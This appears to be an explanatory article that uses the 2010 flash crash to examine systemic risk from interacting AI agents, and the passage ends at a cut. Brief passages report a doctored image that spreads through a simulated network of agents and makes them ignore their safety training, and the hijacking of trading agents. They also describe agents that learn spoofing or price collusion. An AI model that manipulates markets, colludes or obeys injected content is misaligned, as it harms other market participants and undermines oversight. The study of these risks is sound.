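# Flash-crash-style systemic risk from autonomous AI agents

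## What happened in the 2010 flash crash

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as placing orders, with little or no human approval of each step. Agents that share a market or a network respond to one another as well as to the outside world, and a group of them can cause a sudden failure that none of their owners wanted. This is a systemic risk, meaning that the whole system may stop working properly, not just one participant. The best-documented example is the 2010 flash crash in financial markets, which predates today's AI agents.

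On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down for the day fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, and CNNMoney (2010) reported that $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared. The event became known as "the flash crash", and the term now covers any very fast, deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours.

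Most of the detail comes from two investigations. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulators for futures and for shares, published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* in September 2010. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and two colleagues analyzed confidential exchange records of every trade, account by account, in the market where the fall began. All four had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

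### The market where it started

That market was the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It pays out in cash according to the level of the index on a set date, so an investor can gain or shed exposure to the whole US stock market in one trade, without buying or selling any shares. Each E-mini was worth a little over $50,000 that week. A fund that owns shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis as a hedge. If shares drop, the gain on the futures offsets part of the loss.

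The exchange keeps an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. Suppose 500 buy orders wait at 1,100.00 index points, another 500 at 1,099.75 and another 500 at 1,099.50. (Kirilenko and colleagues found an average of roughly 500 at the best price.) A sale of 400 contracts leaves the best price unchanged. A sale of 1,200 uses up the orders at the first two prices and some at the third, so the best price drops by half a point. This drop is the sale's price impact. If only 50 orders had waited at each price, the same sale would have used up the orders at 24 prices and lowered the best price by 6 points. Liquidity is how much people can buy or sell without moving the price much, and the second order book has a tenth as much as the first.

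Buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same moment, so market makers buy from whoever wants to sell now, hold the contracts for a short time and sell them on. Some exchanges require certain firms to do this, but no firm was required to in the E-mini market. The busiest market makers there were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell at very high speed and hold very little at any time. About 15 such accounts did a third of all E-mini trading in the three days before the crash.

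Algorithmic trading uses a computer program to decide when and how much to buy or sell. High-frequency trading firms relied on it, and so did large investors placing big orders. A fund that sold 75,000 contracts at once would drive down the price it received, so it would use a program to sell them in small batches.

### A fixed rule and an AI agent

The selling program at the centre of the 2010 crash used a single input, the recent volume of trading, to calculate how many contracts to sell next. Anyone who knew its formula could have worked out in advance how it would respond to any volume.

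An AI agent built on a large language model, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, works differently. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies and describes a repeating loop in which the system takes in news, prices and charts, retrieves stored information from earlier trades, reasons about what to do, places orders, and adjusts after seeing the result. It dates the first complete trading agents of this sort to about 2022. An owner might tell such an agent to hedge a portfolio by the close of trading and let it decide the size, timing and method of each sale, so nobody could tell from the instruction what those choices would be.

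An AI agent that takes in the falling price might make a crash milder by stopping its sales, or worse by selling everything at once before the price drops further. The 2010 program could do neither, because its rule did not include price. The crash is therefore direct evidence about how automated traders interact, but only indirect evidence about traders that exercise something like judgement.

### From 2:32 to 2:45

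News of the European debt crisis had unsettled traders since the morning, and by 2:30 p.m. New York time the Dow was already down about 2.5%. The VIX, an index of expected volatility, had risen 22.5% since the opening. Waiting buy orders in the E-mini had fallen from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, reports that sellers were having difficulty finding buyers before the big order arrived.

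At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed. Barclays Capital had supplied the selling program, *The New York Times* reported, but Waddell & Reed had chosen its settings. Under those settings, the program's target was 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

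The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year. The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous twelve months, using both manual orders and several programs that took account of price, time and volume. That time, it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

At first the market absorbed the selling. The fast traders built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts, and longer-term investors bought some too. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought E-minis while selling either the matching shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the same index. Their trades transferred the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

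Then, between 2:41 and 2:44, the fast traders sold about 2,000 of their contracts, competing with the mutual fund's program for the same few buyers. The E-mini fell by about 3% in four minutes, and SPY fell with it.

The fast traders still had too few outside buyers, so they sold to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The CFTC and SEC staffs called this a "hot-potato" effect. Waiting buy orders shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds, to a low of 1,056 points. By then the E-mini had fallen by more than 5% since 2:41, and SPY by more than 6%.

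At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, stopped trading for five seconds. Some investors leave standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and one such sale can set off the next. The safeguard halts the market when a chain of these orders would move the price more than 6 points at once. During the halt traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, and an auction then set the reopening price. In those five seconds some of the selling pressure eased and buyers came back. Prices steadied when trading resumed at 2:45:33, then climbed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop.

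The selling program kept running as prices recovered. It sold about 35,000 contracts during the thirteen minutes of the fall, which ended at 2:45, and the other 40,000 by about 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly. It was following the same rule and selling faster, but it did no visible damage once there were enough buyers.

### Why the selling rule sped up

A rule that sells a fixed share of trading volume is meant to keep the seller from pushing down the price. It sells more contracts when the market is busy, because a busy market usually has plenty of buyers, and slows down when the market is quiet. The rule fails when volume rises for some reason other than the arrival of buyers.

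In the three days before the crash, traders exchanged about 5,900 E-minis in an average minute. At that volume, the program's 9 per cent target would have been about 530 contracts a minute, and the whole order would have taken some two hours and twenty minutes. Between 2:41 and 2:44 on 6 May, the fast traders alone traded nearly 140,000 contracts, about a third of the total, so the whole market was trading 100,000 a minute or more. Panic had raised the program's target about seventeenfold, to 9,000 a minute or more, while the number of willing buyers was collapsing. The program fell short of that target and had sold only 35,000 contracts by 2:45.

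The program's own sales also added to the volume it measured. An example with invented numbers shows the loop. Suppose everyone else trades a steady 10,000 contracts a minute, and fast traders pass each contract the program sells among themselves five times before somebody keeps it. Each sale then produces six trades.

| Minute | Contracts the program sells | Trades that result | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|
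| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 5,400 | 15,400 |
| 3 | 1,386 | 8,316 | 18,316 |
| 4 | 1,648 | 9,888 | 19,888 |
| 5 | 1,790 | 10,740 | 20,740 |

By the fifth minute, the program is selling twice as fast as in the second, even though no new investors have started buying or selling. If each sale produces *n* trades, total volume settles at 10,000 / (1 − 0.09*n*) a minute. With six trades per sale, that is about 21,700, and the program's sales level off just below 2,000 a minute. Once *n* passes 11, volume never settles, and the program sells more each minute until it runs out of contracts. If frightened investors double their own trading to 20,000 a minute, every figure in the table doubles.

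The real market was messier than this, but the staffs of the two regulators described the same response. The program sold faster as volume rose, even though buyers had arguably not yet absorbed what it had already sold. The staffs commented that high volume is not necessarily a reliable sign of liquidity, especially in a volatile market. The hot-potato trading is a clear example, since the firms involved traded 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only 200 of them.

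### How the buyers withdrew

A seller can use up the waiting buy orders, but new ones replace them unless the traders who post them withdraw. On 6 May 2010, many of those traders withdrew for good reasons.

One explanation for the crash is that market makers had limited capacity. Kirilenko and colleagues draw on a model by Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang in which market makers keep only enough capacity for ordinary imbalances, because it costs money to stand ready to trade all day. When a sudden excess of sellers exceeds that capacity, the next buyer will step in only at a large discount, so prices can crash even though the value of the shares hasn't changed. The E-mini figures fit this model. The fast traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., longer-term sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, while longer-term buyers bought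 only about 50,000. The gap of about 30,000 was five times the most that the fast traders and market makers held. Most of it went to other traders, probably arbitrageurs, who could take on more because they were selling shares to offset it.

In the stock market the withdrawal was more abrupt. Many firms that supplied buy and sell offers had systems that paused automatically when prices moved past a set limit, so that a person could check before trading resumed. The fall in the E-mini and SPY triggered these pauses at about 2:45. The firms then had to judge whether the prices were real or a data error, whether the exchanges would later cancel the day's trades and leave them with half of a position, and whether their computers could handle the load. Because so many kinds of security had fallen at once, some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms offered worse prices,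 some offered to trade less, and a significant number left the market altogether. Others went back to trading by hand and could keep up with only a few stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

Each switch protected the firm that had installed it. But as firms stopped trading, the order book thinned and each further sale moved the price more, which gave the remaining firms more reason to stop. Individual shares therefore kept falling after 2:45, when the futures had already begun to recover. The falling prices triggered small investors' automatic sell orders when there were almost no buy orders left. Many orders that brokers had taken from the public also reached the exchanges at this point, because the dealers who normally fill such orders themselves had begun to pass them on.

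When a share had no real buyers left, sell orders were filled at stub quotes, which are placeholder prices very far from the market that market makers post because they are required to always quote a price. Trades at these quotes priced some shares at a penny and others at $100,000. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges cancelled them that evening. But over 98% of the two billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. By about 3:00, most securities were trading normally again as firms finished their checks and returned to the market.

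### What the fast traders did

Many people suspected the fast traders of causing the crash, and Kirilenko and colleagues designed their study to examine how these firms had behaved. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts using trading records from 3 to 5 May. An account counted as a go-between if it traded a meaningful amount, ended the day with a position that was small relative to its volume, and stayed close to that position minute by minute. They labelled the 16 busiest go-betweens "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". Accounts kept these labels on 6 May regardless of how they traded that day, so that the study could detect changes in their behaviour.

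They then compared each group's holdings with the price, second by second. The slower market makers tended to buy as the price fell, as textbook accounts describe, but this pattern shifted during the crash. The fast traders tended to buy when the price was rising within a given second and sell when it was falling, and they did so on 6 May much as they had on the three quieter days. Their largest combined holding, about 4,000 contracts, was also normal.

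The fast traders' usual behavior helps explain their part in the fall. On the earlier days, they made about 34% of sales into waiting buy orders, but 55% of such sales for the last 100 contracts before the price ticked down. They noticed sooner than slower firms when the buy orders at a price were about to run out, and sold into the last of them first. When hundreds of orders are waiting at each price, this costs the slower firms a little money. At 2:45:28 on 6 May, fewer than 1,050 buy orders were left in the E-mini book, so the same behavior would use up the orders at one price after another.

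The usual reading of the two investigations is that the fast traders amplified the fall but did not start it. The trigger was a large sale into a nervous market, and the fast traders' selling was one of the amplifiers, the mechanisms that made the fall much bigger than the trigger warranted. The claim that they did not start the fall is well supported, because the firms held far too little to have produced a 30,000-contract gap. The claim that they amplified it rests mainly on timing, because they sold 2,000 contracts just as the price gave way. Kirilenko and colleagues drew no conclusion about cause from their statistics, because prices and holdings affect each other. Their records also contain only completed trades, so they could not see the offers that traders cancelled or never made.

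### The dispute over the large order

The exchange objected at once to the attention on its customer's order. CME Group (2010), its owner, replied that the sale was a genuine hedge by a manager of $75 billion, that it came to 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million contracts, and that it made up less than 9% of trading even while it was running. The figures are right, but volume is a poor yardstick here for the same reason that it was a poor guide for the selling program. It is more telling to compare the order with the gap between longer-term sellers and buyers. Take away the program's 35,000 contracts and the other longer-term sellers sold about 45,000, which is less than the 50,000 that longer-term buyers took. (Some of those buyers came only because the price had dropped, so the comparison flatters the market a little.)

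Nanex, a market data company, went further and argued that the fund's program never accepted a waiting buy order. If so, the program posted its offers and waited for buyers, which would make it unlikely to have pushed the price down. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the program's orders and found that about half were instructions to sell immediately at whatever price was available.

Menkveld and Yueshen also question the official account. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), they present what they call suggestive evidence that arbitrage between the futures and stock markets broke down. A large seller in one market would then have had to rely on buyers in that market alone and accept much lower prices. This seems to conflict with what trading firms told the regulators' staffs, that they were still buying E-minis and selling SPY or shares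 as the price neared its low. The two accounts could both be true if the firms were making these trades, but far too few of them to keep prices in the two markets aligned.

A later reconstruction by Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, based on detailed market data, comes closer to the official view. According to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, they blamed market conditions that day together with a large order that the seller carried out "in a particularly dislocating manner". They thought it highly unlikely that Navinder Sarao, the trader whom the US government accused of manipulating the E-mini that day, could have caused the crash. They also found that reports of completed trades were reaching the market as much as 90 seconds late, a fault unrelated to anyone's trading strategy (UC Santa Cruz, 2016). The plunge from 2:41 to the halt took four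 and a half minutes, so staff at a firm whose safety switch had tripped had good reason to question whether the prices on their screens were real.

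## Why researchers separate this risk from misuse

Debates about harm from AI usually start with two categories, misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that someone intentionally causes with an AI system, such as fraud using a faked voice. An accident is unintended harm caused by a fault in one AI system, such as a self-driving car's failure to recognise a cyclist. The 2010 crash doesn't fit easily into either category. The mutual fund was trying to hedge, its selling program followed its settings exactly, and many of the firms that stopped trading did so because their safeguards worked.

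### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the categories of misuse and accident both focus on the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the technology or a system malfunctions. Remedies then target that step through ethical guidelines, limits on access, better engineering or punishment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a further category, structural risk, for cases in which a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives so that even well-meaning, competent people make dangerous choices. One of their examples is the European railways of 1914. The trains worked as intended, but their interlocking timetables meant that mobilising an army required fast, all-or-nothing decisions, which some historians think helped turn a crisis into a world war.

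One way to separate the categories is to ask how much the chance of harm would fall if one person or system behaved differently. It would fall sharply if a fraudster had other motives or an engineer took more care, but in a structural case it would stay much the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the structural case to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

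An accident involving a faulty system can also have structural causes, such as bad incentives. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

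Structural risk is a broad category that also includes monopolies, job losses and nuclear standoffs. A flash crash belongs to a narrower class called interaction failure, which is unintended harm that arises from how several systems respond to each other, even if each works as designed.

### Sorting failures by what the agents want

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the fullest scheme for classifying this narrower set of risks in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and sort the rest by the agents' goals.

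Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways to reach it. In one experiment, researchers trained one language model on the US convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers deliberately chose conflicting conventions, so the result shows that competent agents can fail together but is little evidence of how often they would.

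Researchers use "conflict" to mean that agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. Overfishing a shared lake is an example. Collusion is the opposite problem, in which agents cooperate even though everyone else depends on them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues use the 2010 crash as a case study but file it under none of these three headings. It could arguably be called conflict, since each firm that stopped trading made the market worse for the others. But that label wouldn't explain how prices fell so far in four minutes, which depended more on how fast the traders reacted, and to what, than on what they wanted. The report covers such causes in a separate list of seven risk factors.

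| Risk factor | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and misjudge or deceive each other | A bargaining agent hides what it would accept |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or link alters the whole group | An error passes from agent to agent |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful traits | Rewards for beating rivals produce aggressive agents |
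| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to each other set off runaway or unpredictable behaviour | A flash crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make threats they can't take back | Automatic military retaliation |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Several safe models each carry out one step of a cyberattack |
| Multi-agent security | Links between agents give attackers new openings | A malicious instruction copies itself from agent to agent |

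Hammond and colleagues assign the 2010 crash to destabilising dynamics and network effects.

### Loops and thresholds

To study destabilising dynamics, researchers treat a group of agents as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change over time according to rules. In a market, these include the price, the waiting orders and each trader's holdings. Each agent reads some of these quantities and acts, and the agents' combined actions produce the next values. If the agents learn, their rules change too.

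A feedback loop arises when a system's output becomes part of its input. In 2010, for example, the selling program's sales added to the volume it measured. Loops can also calm a market, as when a lower price attracts buyers. Flash crashes differ from other runaway loops, such as arms races, in their speed. Firms compete to act faster than their rivals, and so faster than their staff can intervene.

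A small shift can also abruptly change how the whole system behaves, which is called a phase transition. In the invented example of the selling program, total volume would settle at 100,000 contracts a minute if each sale led to ten trades, but would never settle if each led to twelve. A supervisor watching the market go from ten trades per sale to twelve would have little warning that it had crossed a threshold.

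Other systems never settle but don't crash either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes shopping agents that all choose the cheapest supplier. The surge in demand leads that supplier to raise its price, so the agents all switch to the next cheapest, which then raises its price too. Learning can produce similar cycles. Q-learning, a standard method for learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, reliably finds the best strategy for one agent under modest conditions. With several agents it can keep cycling, because what each agent has learned goes out of date as the others learn.

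Mathematicians have also found chaos in models of learning agents, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until prediction becomes impossible. In some of these models, chaos becomes the norm as the number of agents rises. Most of this work uses small, abstract games, and in early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaos among the most advanced AI systems. The evidence for feedback loops is much stronger because they have already disrupted real markets.

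Agents also create unfamiliar conditions for each other. A system that performs well in the conditions it was trained or designed for may perform badly in others, a problem known as distributional shift. On 6 May 2010, a selling rule suited to ordinary trading was used in a market many times busier than usual, and other programs accounted for most of the extra trading.

### How links spread a failure

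Network effects depend on who is connected to whom. In the 2010 flash crash, the main connection between futures and shares was arbitrage, which spread the fall from one market to the other. Arbitrage also brought buyers to the futures market when they were scarce, so cutting the link might have protected shares but made futures fall further. Such connections both spread and absorb a shock, and which effect is larger depends on how much buying power is left in the other market.

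Mistakes can also grow as they pass along a chain. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. Accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, an average loss of four or five percentage points each time. An editor comparing any one rewrite with the previous version might have approved it. Current models would probably lose less at each step, but small losses still add up over a long enough chain.

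### Sensible rules that collide

In *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, Chiodo and Müller (2025) focus on programs that interact without their owners' knowledge. Their clearest example is of two booksellers on Amazon in 2011. Once a day, the first seller's program set its price at 0.9963 times the second's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, possibly because the second seller did not own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in.

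Against a competitor with a fixed price of $40, the programs would have charged $39.85 and $50.82, both reasonable. Against each other, they multiplied the price every day by

0.9963 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.266.

A price that rises by 26.6% a day goes from $20 to more than $20 million in about two months. The two programs eventually offered a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, for $23,698,655.93. If the product of the two multipliers had been below 1, the price would have fallen towards zero instead. Neither seller could have predicted the outcome from its own multiplier alone, because the growth rate depends on both.

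Chiodo and Müller point out that the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of programs. *N* programs form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 programs form 190 and 40 form 780. This growth is a reason not to expect anyone to check every combination, but the number of pairs is a crude measure of danger. Many pairs never interact, while traders in a market all respond to the same price and order book, so a thousand of them can disrupt one another at once.

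*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a December study from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, tries to map such failures across many fields. It lists 17 risks in seven categories, drawn from earlier research and from imagined scenarios about power grids and welfare offices. One is unsafe behaviour in a system whose members are all safe. The study cites the computer scientist John Rushby, who traces this either to an interaction that nobody anticipated or to unexpected behaviour along a known connection. The 2010 crash involved at least the second, since every professional trader knew that arbitrage connected futures to shares.

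The study also separates stable from unstable feedback. A system tends to be stable when some feedback reinforces a change and some counteracts it, and unstable when all of it pushes the same way. This describes the 2010 flash crash well. But the study places herding, in which agents converge on the same behaviour, among risks that build up over a significant period, while a flash crash can begin and end within half an hour. Its categories come mostly from scenarios, and it does not estimate how likely any of the risks is.

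### Four claims, and two tests

Researchers who separate this risk from misuse make four claims: no one intends the harm, testing each agent alone does not reveal it, removing any one agent does not prevent it, and the usual remedies for misuse do not work against it. The 2010 flash crash is one test of these claims. An accident at a single trading firm is another, because it shows whether the claims apply only to harms that arise from interaction between agents.

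On 1 August 2012, a technician at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, forgot to copy new code to a server. The firm's system then failed to record orders as complete and kept resending them. Knight lost $460 million in about 45 minutes, and its shares lost three-quarters of their value. Chiodo and Müller count this as a collision between a few programs inside one firm, but "accident" fits better because, by their own account, it began with the firm's missing code. Like the programs of 2010, Knight's was simple automation, not an AI agent in today's sense.

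Nobody intended either disaster. The absence of intent therefore separates both from misuse, but doesn't separate an interaction failure from an accident.

A check of Knight Capital's server before the market opened could have found the missing code, but the selling program in the 2010 flash crash had no such fault to find. Trading firms commonly test a program by replaying recorded market data, and on data from the three previous days this one would have sold at a modest pace. Recorded volume does not rise when the program sells, so the replay leaves out the feedback loop in which the program's sales raised volume and higher volume made it sell faster. A test with very high volume and a falling price could still have helped, because it would have shown the program selling thousands of contracts a minute into a collapse. Testing an agent alone can show what it would do in such conditions,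 but not whether other agents will produce them.

The claim about removing any one agent is the weakest as it stands. Stopping Knight's program would have ended the losses, as expected for an accident. But removing the mutual fund's program might well have also prevented the crash of 6 May, because longer-term buyers bought more than the other longer-term sellers sold. In the Amazon case, the spiral ended when one seller switched off its program, because a loop between two programs needs both.

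A more careful version of the claim is about the level of risk, as in the avalanche comparison. Without the mutual fund, the market would still have had few waiting buyers, fast traders who sold ahead of slower ones, and safeguards that made many firms withdraw at the same moment. Another large sale could have triggered a crash on another day. The pound's fall in October 2016 supports this version. It dropped about 9% against the dollar in early Asian trading and quickly recovered much of the loss, and the Bank for International Settlements found a combination of factors, with no single clear cause. The claim also becomes stronger as the number of agents grows. Removing one of the 16 busiest fast traders would probably have changed little in 2010, because the other 15 behaved in much the same way.

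The remedies for misuse work badly in both cases. AI companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but a request to sell futures as a hedge is lawful and ordinary. They also ban abusive users, but neither Knight nor the mutual fund was abusing anything. Prosecutors need an offence, although Knight did face a penalty because US rules require brokers to control the risks of their automated orders and the SEC found its controls inadequate. In 2010 the investigators described how the mutual fund's order contributed to the crash, but they didn't accuse the company of an offence. The only person the authorities pursued over that day's trading was a man working from home in London.

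### Sarao's fake orders

Navinder Sarao was a spoofer, a trader who places orders that he means to cancel. A spoofer might offer a large quantity of E-minis for sale a little above the current price, where nobody is likely to buy. Other traders' programs read the order book as a sign that many people want to sell, and lower their own prices. The spoofer profits from the price drop and cancels the fake orders before anyone can take them.

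The CFTC sued Sarao in 2015. It alleged that a program of this kind had put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini for more than two hours on 6 May 2010, until just before the steepest part of the fall. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a US judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

The evidence that Sarao played a large role in the crash is thin. His role matters because the crash is the model case of an unintended disaster, and if he caused it, it began with a crime. Chiodo and Müller write that he triggered it "in part", and that fast-trading programs mistook his orders for a real movement in the market. According to the academic reconstruction of the day, it is highly unlikely that he could have caused the crash. He tried to keep his fake sell orders from trading, so they can explain little of the 30,000-contract gap between longer-term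 sellers and buyers. During the thirteen minutes of the fall, the mutual fund sold real contracts worth nearly ten times as much as the pressure that the CFTC attributed to him. He may well have made already nervous traders more nervous, but available trading records cannot show how many buyers he scared away.

Distinguishing triggers from amplifiers answers part of the objection. Even if Sarao had been the trigger, he did not design the volume-based selling rule or the safeguards that took so many firms out of the market. Prosecuting spoofers removes one kind of trigger but leaves the amplifiers in place, and an innocent sale or a false news story could still activate them.

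An attacker who understands the amplifiers is a harder case. They could sell just enough to push prices past the limits at which firms' systems pause, then profit from the panic. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) warns that an attacker who takes over one AI trading agent could use it to spread errors to other market participants. In a simulation that Hammond and colleagues describe, researchers introduced a single doctored image into a network of up to one million agents that could read both text and images. The image spread through the agents' routine exchanges and made them ignore their safety training. The number of rounds it needed to spread grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles each round, one becomes a million in 20 rounds.

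An attack designed to make agents amplify the harm would be both misuse and interaction failure. The attacker intends the harm, and the system's design determines how large it is. The distinction still helps divide the work, because the police can pursue the attacker while the exchange repairs the weakness. It doesn't determine how much of the loss to blame on each, and a court could reasonably hold the attacker responsible for all of it, since the amplification was the point of the attack.

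One order can also play both roles. The mutual fund's order triggered the fall at 2:32 and was amplifying it by 2:44, because its program sold faster as volume rose. No one can observe how far prices would have fallen without the amplifiers, so their share of the fall has to be estimated. AI agents may also make it unclear whether manipulation was intended. A case study in the Hammond report concerns agents that learn to manipulate financial markets. If an agent told only to make money discovers spoofing by trial and error, no person intended the manipulation, even though it serves a purpose.

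### Is it only financial risk under a new name?

Some economists see little need for a new category. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory to conclude that AI worsens weaknesses the financial system already has: debt, shortages of cash and buyers under stress, and the difficulty of seeing what others hold. AI does this because it processes information better and faster, because firms use the same data, and because each firm often does best by doing what the others do. Crises become faster and more severe, but their basic causes stay the same. In his lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) objects that "a list of triggers is not a systemic-risk analysis". He classes "a runaway algorithm or a trading outage" as a non-systemic problem, so Knight Capital would not count as systemic either.

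For finance, this criticism is largely right. Bank runs are much older than computers, and economists had models of sudden shortages of buyers before anyone built a trading agent on a language model. But the criticism also supports separating this risk from misuse, because none of those old weaknesses depends on a wrongdoer. The case that the risk is new is stronger outside finance. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* accepts that runs and crashes are familiar, but argues that fast, large-scale loops are new in markets outside high-frequency trading, as businesses use agents to sell and consumers use them to buy. Those markets mostly lack the trading halts and detailed records that financial markets adopted after past crises.

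Safety engineers might raise a different objection, since they have long used "accident" for disasters that no single fault explains. Haynes (2026), in *From latent risk to market collapse*, applies one of their standard tools, the Swiss cheese model, to flash crashes. In this model, each layer of defence is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. His five layers are circuit breakers, controls on trading programs, monitoring of liquidity, regulators and human intervention. On this view, an interaction failure is an accident. The disagreement is mostly about a word, but the narrow meaning common in AI debates has practical effects. People who think of accidents as faults in one system tend to invest in making that system more robust and easier to interpret, but the selling program in the 2010 flash crash was already easy to interpret.

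### Liability, testing and who must act

Suppose an investor's automatic order had sold a share for a penny during the 2010 flash crash and the exchanges had let the trade stand. The investor would have struggled to find anyone to sue. The mutual fund had placed a lawful order, the fast traders had traded as they always did, and many of the firms that withdrew had no duty to stay. Hammond and colleagues explain that liability often requires someone to have failed to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user of an agent should have expected the harm, perhaps neither is liable. Where several parties are at fault, courts can apply joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole loss from any one of them, but this helps only after a court has found somebody at fault.

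Liability may not deter firms enough even when fault is clear. Yadav argues in the *Virginia Law Review* that trading firms in automated markets can easily create risks far larger than they could set money aside for or pay for afterwards. Once damages exceed what a firm owns, the threat of making it pay the full amount adds little deterrence.

Other lawyers doubt that AI requires new principles. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the common assumption that AI is so disruptive to liability law. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, reject a single rule for AI. Depending on the setting and the kind of harm, they would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability (which makes a party pay even if it took every reasonable care) or special legislation. Their approach leaves room to treat a crash among many agents differently from a defective car.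 The gap in liability may also shrink as the risks become better known. A firm that ran a program today that sold regardless of price could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the danger, because regulators published an account of it in 2010.

In ordinary speech, the word "accident" can still imply that someone was at fault. In a discussion under the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Companies could find that suggestion convenient, even though an exchange that ignores a known weakness, or a firm that installs a program without asking what others are running, has made a choice.

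Testing would also have to cover groups of agents. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, as far as they knew, developers of the most advanced models ran security tests only on individual systems. Groups are harder to test. Researchers still don't know which chains of events to look for. A realistic simulation with thousands of advanced agents costs too much, and a cheaper one may leave out the behaviour that matters. Rival companies would also need to test their agents together, which could expose commercial secrets. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help through their AI safety institutes.

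Much of the responsibility then moves from the agent's owner to whoever can see the whole system. Chiodo and Müller argue that existing governance fails at this point. An owner knows at best what its own program does, and only the operators of markets, roads or online platforms can observe how programs interact. No general register records which programs are running, few rules require anyone to disclose their use, and outside fields such as aviation almost anyone may release one without a licence. In finance, operators can also intervene. In 2010, the exchange's automatic halt gave E-mini buyers time to return, though no trader had asked for one. Politicians have begun to direct questions to those who oversee the whole system. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that in June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions about herding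 and correlated decisions by AI trading agents.

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently from Darius and colleagues, who use it for serious damage to a system as a whole or to society. In the Act, it means large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models, whether they come from misuse, accident or anything else. Article 51 presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the resulting duties fall on the company that provides the model. A thousand trading agents built on a smaller model could crash a market without those duties applying to anyone, unless the European Commission had separately designated that model.

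## How similar models make the same mistake at once

In the 2010 flash crash, rival high-speed trading firms ran their own programs, yet they sold at the same moment because those programs responded alike to a thinning order book. AI agents may be even more alike, since many owners build them on models from the same few companies. Researchers use the term "model monoculture" when many users rely on one AI model, or on a few that behave alike. Such reliance can lead to correlated errors, which are mistakes that several agents make in the same direction at the same time. For example, if a widely used model misreads a piece of news, thousands of agents built on it can misread it together.

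### Why shared errors do not cancel

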